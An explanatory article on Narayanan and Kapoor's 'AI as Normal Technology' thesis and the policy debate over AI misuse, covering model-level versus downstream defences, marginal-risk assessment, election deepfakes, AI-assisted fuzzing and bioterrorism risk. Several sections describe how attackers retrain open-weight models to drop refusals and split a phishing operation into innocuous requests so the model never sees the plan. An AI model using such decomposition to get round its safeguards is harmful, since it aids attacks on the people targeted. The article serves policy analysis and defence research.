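# "AI as Normal Technology" and the dispute over near-term catastrophic AI misuse

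## What Narayanan and Kapoor argued about misuse before 2025

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, perhaps transformative but still a tool that people can control without drastic policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Readers often merge two of its claims, though either could be true without the other. The economic claim is that AI's effects will take decades to spread because organisations change slowly. The security claim is that the main defences against harmful uses of AI belong outside the AI model, at the points where an attack would land. Narayanan and Kapoor had worked out most of the security claim by the end of 2024, in a handful of essays and one large collaborative paper.

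### The authors and the terms

Narayanan is a professor of computer science and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor is finishing a doctorate at the same centre and will join the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor in autumn 2027. Their newsletter was originally called "AI Snake Oil", and a book of the same title followed in September 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor describe that project as "calling out dubious and harmful AI applications deployed here and now". One early post criticised a tool that Toronto had used, with poor results, to predict when a public beach would be safe.

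Misuse, in this debate, means that a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, as distinct from an accident or an AI system acting against its user's intent. Catastrophic misuse kills many people or does comparable damage, for instance through a biological attack or an attack on infrastructure. Most of the cases Narayanan and Kapoor examined before 2025 were much smaller, such as scam emails, fake images and false political claims.

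Developers try to prevent misuse with model-level safeguards, which are protections in or around the model itself. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, which the field calls alignment, and filter its inputs and outputs. These safeguards work best when the model stays on the developer's servers. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Meta's language model Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion were the standard examples in 2024. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

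### Why the model cannot tell

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an early essay with the philosopher Seth Lazar, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that alignment had stopped chatbots from showing offensive text to ordinary users and slowed down casual troublemakers such as a teenage bully. But it could not stop someone with a small budget from paying a programmer to strip the refusals from an open model, or a government from training its own. They concluded that defenders had to prepare for a world in which unaligned models exist.

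In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that even a model with unbreakable refusals could be misused. They were responding to the suggestion that better alignment and tighter control of weights might fix the problem.

Their main example, which they used again in 2025, is phishing, or email that tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. Suppose an attacker wants a message telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that a document needs attention. Offices send messages like this every day. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker has no reason to show it to the model. Whether the message is harmful therefore depends on who sends it and why, and the model's input includes neither fact. To ensure that the model never writes a phishing email, a developer has to make it refuse to write any email. Any narrower rule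 will let attackers through and also block some legitimate marketing emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argued that defences must be mainly at the "attack surfaces", the places where attackers put AI outputs to use. The defences against phishing are email scanners and blacklists of harmful web addresses. Defenders have improved these for two decades, and they do not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

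Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same argument to disinformation and biology. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately. They cited research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false ones did. A would-be bioterrorist can find information on pathogens online, and the harder work is obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the agent. Most of the questions that arise during that work are about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to ensure that it never helped.

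The argument is less secure for biological misuse than for phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor granted that AI could help with the hard practical steps, and a correction to their essay shows that the argument depends as much on what legitimate users would lose from a refusal as on whether a model can recognise misuse. They had first listed non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception, a harm that a model could recognise by itself. A reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person pictured agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the point, and added that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nudity because little of value is lost. By that reasoning, a blanket refusal is worthwhile wherever it blocks a grave harm and legitimate users lose little, which might be true of some narrow areas of virology. A reply of May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued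 more generally that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

The essay's position was already softer than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They wrote that alignment and red teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, are not useless. They argued that any model can be misused, so red teams should instead investigate what new abilities the latest models give attackers and thus give defenders early warning. They wanted outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that builds an effective attack tool must then admit to releasing a dangerous product. They also saw an advantage in closed models, because a company can review hundreds of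 queries from one account and spot a pattern of abuse, which is far easier than judging each request as it arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that downstream defences shift the burden of AI misuse onto everyone other than AI developers. They wrote that developers morally ought to bear some of it, but that there was no legal way to make them.

### Marginal risk and the phishing test

If the main defences lie outside the model, releasing a model openly may matter less than it seems to. In February 2024, the Commerce Department was preparing a report on open models for President Biden. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), whose 25 authors included Narayanan, proposed assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning how much danger they add beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already make possible.

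They adapted a six-step method from computer security. One of their test cases was a 2023 paper by Hazell, which argued that language models let scammers scale up spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to each victim. The steps are as follows.

1. Identify the threat, including the attacker and the attacker's resources. Hazell did this clearly: low-skilled scammers plan the campaign and leave the writing to a language model.
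2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Scammers were phishing long before, so an analyst needs to know how much damage they already do. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but no broader picture.
3. Establish the existing defences. Email providers scan messages and the senders' network traffic, and operating systems warn users about malware. Hazell mentioned some defences without examining how well they work.
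4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Cheap, fluent text adds to the danger only if more attacks succeed, which means that the messages must get past filters built to catch phishing from any author. Hazell offered no evidence that they do.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever risk is new. Hazell discussed AI-based defences, but not whether anyone needs more of them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The claim assumes, for example, that existing filters will fail, and it loses force if writing the email was always the cheap part. Hazell left such assumptions unexamined.

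Kapoor and colleagues found the risk from AI-written phishing unproven but did not rule it out. They did not themselves test whether filters catch AI-written messages as well as human-written ones.

They scored seven studies this way, one for each commonly feared misuse, and judged six incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk. A study of disinformation counted the savings from generating text but not the cost of distributing it, which probably matters more. A biosecurity study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made no comparison with what a web search would turn up. Only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material addressed every step. Kapoor and colleagues noted that a study with a gap is not necessarily wrong, but cannot on its own show an added danger to society.

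The MIT study mattered because its authors had urged policymakers to stop the spread of model weights. In a summary for the newsletter, Kapoor and colleagues compared it with two follow-ups, from the research institute RAND and from OpenAI, which, unlike the MIT study, used the internet as a baseline. Neither found that people with a language model did significantly better at gathering bioweapons information than people with the internet alone. Both follow-ups tested models from 2023 and early 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that OpenAI had tested the wrong thing, since a few hours of searching for information is a small part of making a weapon. For the same reason, a null result on information is little evidence about whether AI could help somebody obtain a laboratory or work in one.

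When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method themselves, they got different results for different cases. They found considerable marginal risk and weak defences for non-consensual intimate imagery, because anyone could tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and the models were already widely available. But they found low marginal risk for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could run the same tools on their own code first.

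The method has limits, which its authors acknowledged. It does not include a comparison of a model's risks and benefits, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release the model, and it covers only dangers that people have already identified. It also tends to favour release in practice, because a risk that nobody has measured properly counts as undemonstrated.

### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

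In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the ease of producing text with AI would not bring a wave of political misinformation, because the hard part is getting people to see and believe false content, and AI does little to help with that. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. Elections around the world that year gave Kapoor and Narayanan a chance to check their prediction.

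In December 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. The other 39 included four financial scams that were not political messages. They estimated that each of these 39 would have cost a few hundred dollars or less to make without AI, using a video editor or a voice actor.

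They also cited the News Literacy Project, an educational group, which counted seven "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or crudely cut video, for every AI-generated item in misinformation about the 2024 US election. The best-known deepfake of the year, a robocall in Joe Biden's voice telling people in New Hampshire not to vote, played a static recording that an impersonator could have made. Its maker received a $6 million fine under rules that apply with or without AI.

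This is decent evidence against the flood of AI fakes that many had forecast, but weaker evidence about why it didn't happen. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that the database might have many missing entries, and covert operations are the most likely to be missing. The cost of copying a fake also doesn't show how many voters believed it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for the pattern, which is that political consultants and influencers made their use of AI obvious or flattering because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Anonymous or foreign operators have less reason to fear either. Still, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later cited election manipulation as a widely predicted risk that had "not materialized".

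### Why they give no odds

Warnings of mass death could still be right even though a warning about deepfakes was wrong. Many people in AI safety assess such warnings by multiplying the estimated probability of a catastrophe by the stakes. By this reasoning, even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected such probability estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

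Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster can base a probability on past cases, as a car insurer does with accident records, or calculate it from a model of how the event comes about. The first method requires a reference class, a set of sufficiently similar past events, and human extinction through AI has none. Astronomers use the second method for asteroids, where physics links the size of an impact to its frequency, but nobody has such a model for technological progress and governance. Forecasts of extinction through AI therefore rest on personal judgement. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. The upper-quartile estimate among the AI experts was at least a hundred times the lower-quartile estimate among the forecasters.

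Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a track record can't show whom to trust about rare events, because it would never expose a forecaster who rates every one-in-a-million risk at one in a hundred. They imagined one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but raises anything below a floor, ε, of 1% to that floor. The two differ only on rare events, so the first forecaster's average advantage is tiny. It is of order ε² under the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability given to what happened, and ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared error. The noise in an average over *N* forecasts shrinks only as √(0.1/*N*), so telling the two apart takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic score and about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score.

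A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer relies more on political principle than on statistics. They wrote that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the restriction. Readers who do not share that premise can accept everything they say about forecasting and still favour precaution.

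The argument is also strongest against extinction, which has no precedent. Analysts can count past terrorist attacks and cyberattacks, so estimating the odds of a deliberate attack with AI requires less extrapolation. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless extended the argument to AI risk in general in 2025, so they give no odds of a mass-casualty event. Their view therefore can't be scored against a number, and the lack of one doesn't imply that they consider such an event "very unlikely."

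### Attacks that a model runs itself

In nearly all of this work, a person carries out the attack and AI supplies part of it, such as an email, an image or information. The 2024 paper illustrates what models could then do in security with one example, a short function containing a known flaw that both ChatGPT and Llama 2 identified. It rated the cyber risk as low on two stated assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers and that the balance between them would not shift dramatically as models improved. Kapoor and colleagues warned that little marginal risk today does not rule out risk later.

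In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted early warning of any system able to automate a whole attack, from searching social media for a target to stealing the data and covering its tracks. They could not test their position against such a system until the cyber-capable models of 2026. The test could count against their position in two ways. A model that runs the entire operation has much more context than one asked for a single email, so safeguards inside the model have more information to use. And filters and patches that keep up with human attackers may not keep up with software that carries out every step by itself.

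## The April 2025 essay's case for defending downstream of the model

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor made their 2024 arguments about misuse part of a larger account of how technologies change societies. They meant the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat the technology. They were arguing against the view that AI may soon become superintelligent, or far more capable than any human, and that the main task is to stop it from taking over.

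"AI as Normal Technology" describes the median outcome, the middle of the range of futures it treats as possible, and attaches no probabilities to it. A reader can accept this forecast and still worry about the bad end of the range, which includes catastrophic misuse. The essay leaves out military AI because much of it is classified and it has its own dynamics. It also does not consider what might come after a world in which AI is much more advanced than today's but people still control it.

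In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so society has many points at which it can intervene. Their economic and security arguments both start from that claim but rely on quite different evidence.

### Why the economic effects should be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides of a World Bank talk on the essay, Narayanan used programming as an example. The language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product,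 and the early adopters are individuals who build simple apps with it.

Methods can improve quickly, but the later stages cannot move as fast, partly because a tool can do well on tests without working reliably. A sepsis prediction tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn from crashes on public roads.

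Even a technology that works can take a generation to raise productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. Electric power barely affected measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station. According to David's figures, as summarised by Pethokoukis (2023) in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories around 1900 and did not reach half until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept the machinery that carried its power around the building. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory around the flow of production, but this required new buildings, new training and engineers who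 had done it before.

Narayanan and Kapoor cited a finding from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming had surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. They multiplied the share of work hours by 25%, the median productivity gain in five experiments, to estimate that AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. They cautioned that results from small experiments may not carry over to the whole economy.

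Bick and colleagues took the same data as evidence that people were adopting generative AI quickly. It had reached about 40% of adults in two years, while the internet had reached 20% in two years and the personal computer 20% in three. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the comparison leaves out how much people use each technology and how expensive computers were. The two readings are compatible, since many people tried AI early but most of them used it little.

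Newer figures show AI use at work growing from a low base. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which covers later rounds of the same survey, reports that the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours with AI assistance rose from 4.1%, already above the range that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted, to 6.3%. Workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of their hours, up from 1.6%. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in each of more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations.

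All of this concerns economic effects and doesn't show that misuse is unlikely. Diffusion is slow because hospitals have to validate tools, firms have to retrain staff and legislatures have to change laws, none of which a fraudster has to do. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers now deploy new capabilities to everyone at once, which may be all an attacker needs, even though an employer still has a long process ahead. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they say outright that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. The case that society can cope with misuse therefore can't rely on slow diffusion.

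### A chain of harmless-looking steps

The case begins with phishing again, but the 2025 version covers a whole operation instead of a single email. The attacker scans social media profiles, picks out employees who have posted personal details, writes each of them a tailored message, and uses the passwords they give away to get into their accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no step is malicious in itself and that the harm comes from how the steps are combined. Only the attacker's own code contains the plan, and it sends the model one request at a time and combines the results, so the model never receives the plan.

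"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that refusals are inherently weak and that better training is unlikely to fix this. The argument is convincing for an attack's research and writing, since marketing departments do the same work every day. It is less convincing for the last step, because logging in with someone else's password is a crime whatever the purpose. A model might still fail to recognize this if the attacker presents the task as an ordinary login.

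Narayanan and Kapoor oppose giving a model access to users' personal data, such as their search history, even though it might help the model distinguish a marketer from a thief. Such access violates least privilege, the security principle that each part of a system should have access only to what it needs for its task. A model that holds everyone's private data becomes a target for attackers, who can steal the data by tricking the model or breaking into it. Every honest user would face this new risk so that a few dishonest ones could be caught. The objection applies to personal data, but not to every kind of context. A company that reviews the requests from one account, as Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended in 2024, learns a good deal about intent without reading anyone's private email.

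As in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to keep aligning models but want the primary defences downstream of the model. They had already named email filters, and they now add browsers that warn about malicious sites, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and training for employees. These defences act at different moments, so if a phishing email gets past the filter, the browser can still warn the employee who clicks on the link.

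Narayanan and Kapoor extend the pattern to other fields in a sentence or two each. They recommend stronger programmes for finding software flaws to defend against cyberattacks, and controls such as screening where an attacker would buy materials for biological weapons. The evidence for the biological controls is much thinner than for phishing defences, which email providers can assess by measuring how much of the constant flow of phishing gets through. Biological attacks are so rare that nobody can measure how well the controls would hold up against a determined attacker.

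### AI as a tool for defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting AI would hinder the people who protect systems. Defenders can run bug-finding tools on their own code first, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024, so giving both sides better tools often favours defence. If developers train models to be useless at finding bugs, defenders lose the tool, while determined attackers can train their own.

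Their example is Google's use of language models in fuzzing, a method of testing software by feeding it random input until something breaks. Google runs a free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, for open-source projects. Somebody has to write a small function, or fuzz target, for each part of the code that the service is to test, and the maintainers of these projects are often volunteers. As a result, the service reached only about 30% of an average project's code. Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) describes how a language model took over the writing:

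1. A tool picks out a promising part of the code that existing tests barely reach.
2. The language model writes a fuzz target for it.
3. The system compiles and runs the target, and if it fails to compile, returns the errors to the model for another try.
4. The system measures how much more of the code the tests now reach.

In one sample project, tinyxml2, the tested share of the code rose from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to do the same.

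At that stage the method had rediscovered a known flaw but found no new ones. By November 2024, according to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), it had found 26 new ones in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet relies on for security. That flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google judged that the existing human-written targets could not have found it.

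This is good evidence that AI helps defenders find flaws. Whether they end up ahead depends on how quickly flaws are fixed, because attackers can search open-source code too, and they can exploit a flaw until someone writes a fix and users install it. Google reported the OpenSSL flaw on 16 September 2024, and the fix came out a month later. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledged that finding more flaws adds to the work of maintainers, who are already overwhelmed by AI-written submissions. Google's service now also uses an AI agent to draft and test fixes, but so far only for memory errors in C and C++ programs, and Google engineers review each fix before sending it out.

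The economic argument also starts to count against the security argument when it comes to repair, because hospitals and small firms that are slow to adopt AI for their ordinary work will probably be slow to adopt it for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend incentives for defenders to adopt AI, which suggests they do not expect adoption to happen by itself.

### The case against nonproliferation

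Of the alternatives, Narayanan and Kapoor most want governments to reject nonproliferation. It means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models. They argue that it would be hard to enforce and would leave society weaker.

Enforcement is difficult because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. States and rich organisations can easily afford to train a leading model, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price for everyone else. Criminals can ignore a licence requirement. Governments could monitor the data centres where developers train models, but as training gets cheaper they would have to monitor more data centres and use increasingly harsh powers to do so.

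The cost argument is strongest for governments and large companies. A small terrorist group cannot train a leading model, so it depends on someone else to release, sell or lose one. Restrictions on release could therefore delay such a group even if they did not stop a rival state, and many fears about biological misuse center on small groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation is brittle. It works only until someone leaks a model's weights, a safeguard fails or an adversary learns to train a comparable model, and a society that had relied on it would then have few other defenses. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan added that holding such shocks back would make them more sudden. Restrictions would also leave fewer suppliers, so a flaw in one model would expose the many products that ran on it, just as worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft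 Windows. And if only a few companies had leading models, only their staff could do the safety research that requires full access to one.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any safety measure, not just government policy, that moves control from users towards developers or the state. Their definition includes deleting dangerous knowledge from a model, preventing customers from retraining it, and relying on it to judge its users' intentions. They write that, "with limited exceptions," such measures weaken resilience and make AI risks worse in the long run. This is a much stronger claim than saying refusals are insufficient, and it is hard to reconcile with their view that alignment usefully slows down casual attackers.

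They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They accept that the risk is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. But they think this no more makes bioterror "an AI risk" than online information makes it an internet risk. Restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment work whether or not the attacker has used a language model. They would be glad if fear of AI led governments to spend more on preventing pandemics, but they think relabelling an old danger as an AI risk would divert effort into measures aimed at AI.

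AI could still increase the danger even if a control works equally well against attackers with and without it. If twice as many try, twice as many will get through. Calling AI a "normal technology" does not settle how much it adds to the number or skill of potential attackers. That is a question of marginal risk, a concept Narayanan and Kapoor had helped define a year earlier.

### Four groups of resilience policies

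In place of nonproliferation, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, an idea they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. It means acting before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. It also means preparing for shocks that need not cause harm, such as the sudden release of a model that could help a bioterrorist. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups:

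- **Protecting society's foundations:** for example a free press and fair labour markets, especially where AI weakens them.
- **Building the capacity to respond:** research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- **Defences that help whatever AI becomes:** early warning systems, protections against known risks, incentives for software developers and other defenders to use AI, mandatory reporting of incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
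- **Spreading AI and its oversight widely:** more competition, including through open-weight releases, broad access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies could backfire if AI became superintelligent, because they would make it harder to control.

"AI as Normal Technology" expresses the hope that people on all sides can support all its proposals except the policies for spreading AI widely, which it recommends pursuing cautiously and being ready to reverse. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a government that changed course could stop only future releases. Open releases also help attackers whether or not AI ever becomes superintelligent.

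The list includes no cost estimates and does not rank the policies by priority. Paul Ohm, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell in June 2026, thought Narayanan and Kapoor relied too much on resilience and gave too little attention to the power of AI companies.

### How the two kinds of defence combine

An example with invented numbers illustrates the choice between defences. Suppose a phishing attempt has to get past an email filter, a browser warning and an alert employee, each of which independently stops half of the attempts that reach it. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of attempts get through. Suppose also that a model-level safeguard stops 90% of attempts while it works, but none once attackers get around it, for instance by switching to an open-weight model without refusals.

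| Defences (all numbers invented) | Attempts that get through while the safeguard works | Attempts that get through once attackers bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Three downstream layers, no safeguard | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Safeguard alone | 10% | 100% |
| Safeguard and three layers | 1.25% | 12.5% |

While it works, the safeguard alone does slightly better than the three layers together, but once attackers bypass it, no protection is left. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about this brittleness. The two kinds of defence also add to each other. Putting the safeguard in front of the layers cuts successful attacks to a tenth while it holds, and when it fails, defenders are no worse off than with the layers alone.

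A safeguard increases risk only if it leads people to neglect the other layers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this, since they write that reliance on nonproliferation draws attention away from downstream defences. Suppose two of the three layers lapse. The safeguard and the remaining layer then let through 5% of attempts while the safeguard works and 50% once attackers bypass it. If attackers bypass it in a share *p* of attempts, the total share that gets through is 0.05 + 0.45*p*, which is worse than with the three layers alone if *p* exceeds one-sixth. So the strong claim that model-level measures increase risk depends on how much they crowd out other defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no evidence on that.

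The 12.5% is too optimistic because real layers are not independent. An attacker skilled enough to fool the filter is more likely than average to fool the employee too. In the extreme case, half of all attackers get past every layer and the other half get past none. Each layer would still stop half of all attempts when tested alone, but the three together would let through 50%. Layers can also share a weakness, for example if the filter and the browser rely on the same AI model to recognise a scam.

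Attackers can also try more than once. With a 12.5% chance of success per attempt, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1.25% per attempt, the chance is still 12%. Layers that are good enough for phishing, where a company can usually recover from one successful email, may be far too weak against an attack that could kill thousands of people if it succeeds once.

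## Replies from safety researchers and the evidence on biology, 2025 to late 2026

Biology is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of misuse, because a single successful attack could kill many people and defenders have few past attacks to learn from. The best-known debate about their essay, with the research group AI Futures Project, hardly touched on biology. Two weeks before the essay came out, the group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Most of the evidence on biology came from other researchers.

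### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is mostly about superintelligence, but several of its arguments are relevant to misuse.

It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at cautious ones such as hospitals. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

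Narayanan and Kapoor are right that counting users is a poor way to measure how far AI has changed medicine. But the point about bold users is stronger for misuse than for medicine, because how soon a new kind of attack appears depends on the boldest attackers.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that ordinary security can stop a far stronger adversary. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password stops every attacker except the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which nothing can stop. The project is concerned with a hostile superintelligence, not a human attacker, and accepts that ordinary defences might work indefinitely if AI stays weak. The argument would also apply to misuse if AI gave common criminals the abilities of an intelligence service, and the cyber-capable models of 2026 tested whether it would.

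A third argument is about uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against human intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project replied that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if it were absent. It gave the example of early 2020, when some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about because nobody had shown that the virus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioterrorism is a real risk, so they don't dismiss it as speculative. But the example does count against treating AI's contribution to bioterrorism as negligible until somebody has measured it, as the marginal-risk method tends to do in practice.

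Narayanan and Kapoor argued that spreading AI widely makes society more resilient. In a passage on human attackers, the AI Futures Project asked whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after a large attack would rather deal with a few big banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The objection is fair, because having many suppliers protects society when one fails but makes it harder to cut anybody off.

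Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer point by point, because they felt the reply "mostly talks past us". Their guide doesn't discuss biology. It says that if they turn out to be wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

In November 2025, both teams signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Nicholas Carlini had drafted after bringing them together. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and cheaper. This does not settle the dispute over misuse, since people have used normal technologies to kill. None of the article's eleven points is about people misusing AI. The two most relevant are that governments can help coordinate defences that AI companies cannot put in place themselves,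 and that defenders can use AI against cyberattacks and other threats. Both teams therefore see some value in defences outside the model, but they do not say whether those defences are enough.

### When it makes sense to restrict a capability

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, had already proposed a way to decide such cases. Hazell also wrote the phishing paper that Kapoor and colleagues later judged incomplete. Anderljung and Hazell agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that restricting a capability is usually a blunt tool, because measures taken closer to the harm can take account of what the attacker is doing. They think a restriction is more likely to be justified when the possible harm is severe, later measures don't work well enough, and the restriction can be targeted so that honest users lose little.

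They express the trade-off as a product of two ratios:

- **Value ratio:** (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)
- **Targetedness ratio:** (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (effect on each misuse caught ÷ effect on each use caught)

Multiplying these together gives the harm a restriction prevents divided by the benefit it destroys. A result above 1 favours the restriction, leaving aside the cost of running it. In a hypothetical case, one request in a million is malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of malicious requests and 1% of honest ones. The filter is then worthwhile if the average misuse does more than about 11,000 times as much harm as the average honest request does good. A scam email probably falls short, because most scams fail and the victim's loss is limited. A request for help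 starting an epidemic could exceed the threshold many times over, even if only one such request in a million led to an epidemic.

Anderljung and Hazell applied their criteria to both kinds of case. For phishing, they raised much the same difficulties as Narayanan and Kapoor a year later, but still thought some restriction might be justified. A developer could keep its most advanced models on its own servers, log suspicious requests and investigate customers who repeatedly produce text suited to phishing.

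Anderljung and Hazell's other case was a drug-discovery model that researchers had used in 2021 to generate a list of toxic molecules. They found the argument for restriction much stronger here, because there are too many possible targets to protect and punishment comes too late for the victims. A developer could block highly toxic results and let approved researchers apply for access. Some attackers would build their own models, but fewer people would be able to cause harm. Even so, they thought that controls outside AI, such as chemical suppliers screening orders, probably mattered more.

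The phishing argument therefore applies only partly to biology. A model still can't determine who is asking or why, but nobody can refine defences against engineered epidemics by trial and error, the way email providers refine their filters.

### More attempts against the same defences

Controls on dangerous materials may stop the same share of attackers with or without AI, but more attempts still mean more successes. If AI raises the number of attempts tenfold and each attempt's chance of success stays the same, the expected number of successes also rises tenfold.

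Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 1%. With a hundred attempts, it rises to 9.5%. To return the expected number of successes to its original level, defenders would have to cut the chance per attempt to one in ten thousand. That would take more than three extra layers of the kind described earlier, each independently stopping half of all attempts.

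GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the danger down further, into six parameters. They run from the number of people with the resources and intent, through their chances of technical and operational success, to the likelihood of an epidemic and the number of deaths. Modest increases in these parameters multiply. If AI doubled the number of people able to try and made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes would be 2.8 times as high.

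The increase could also be smaller than the simple calculation suggests. Knowledge doesn't give anyone a motive, and people who need AI to make an attempt will probably be less skilled than those who don't, which lowers the average chance of success. The danger can grow even if defences don't get worse, but how much it grows depends on how much AI helps beginners.

### Tests on a screen

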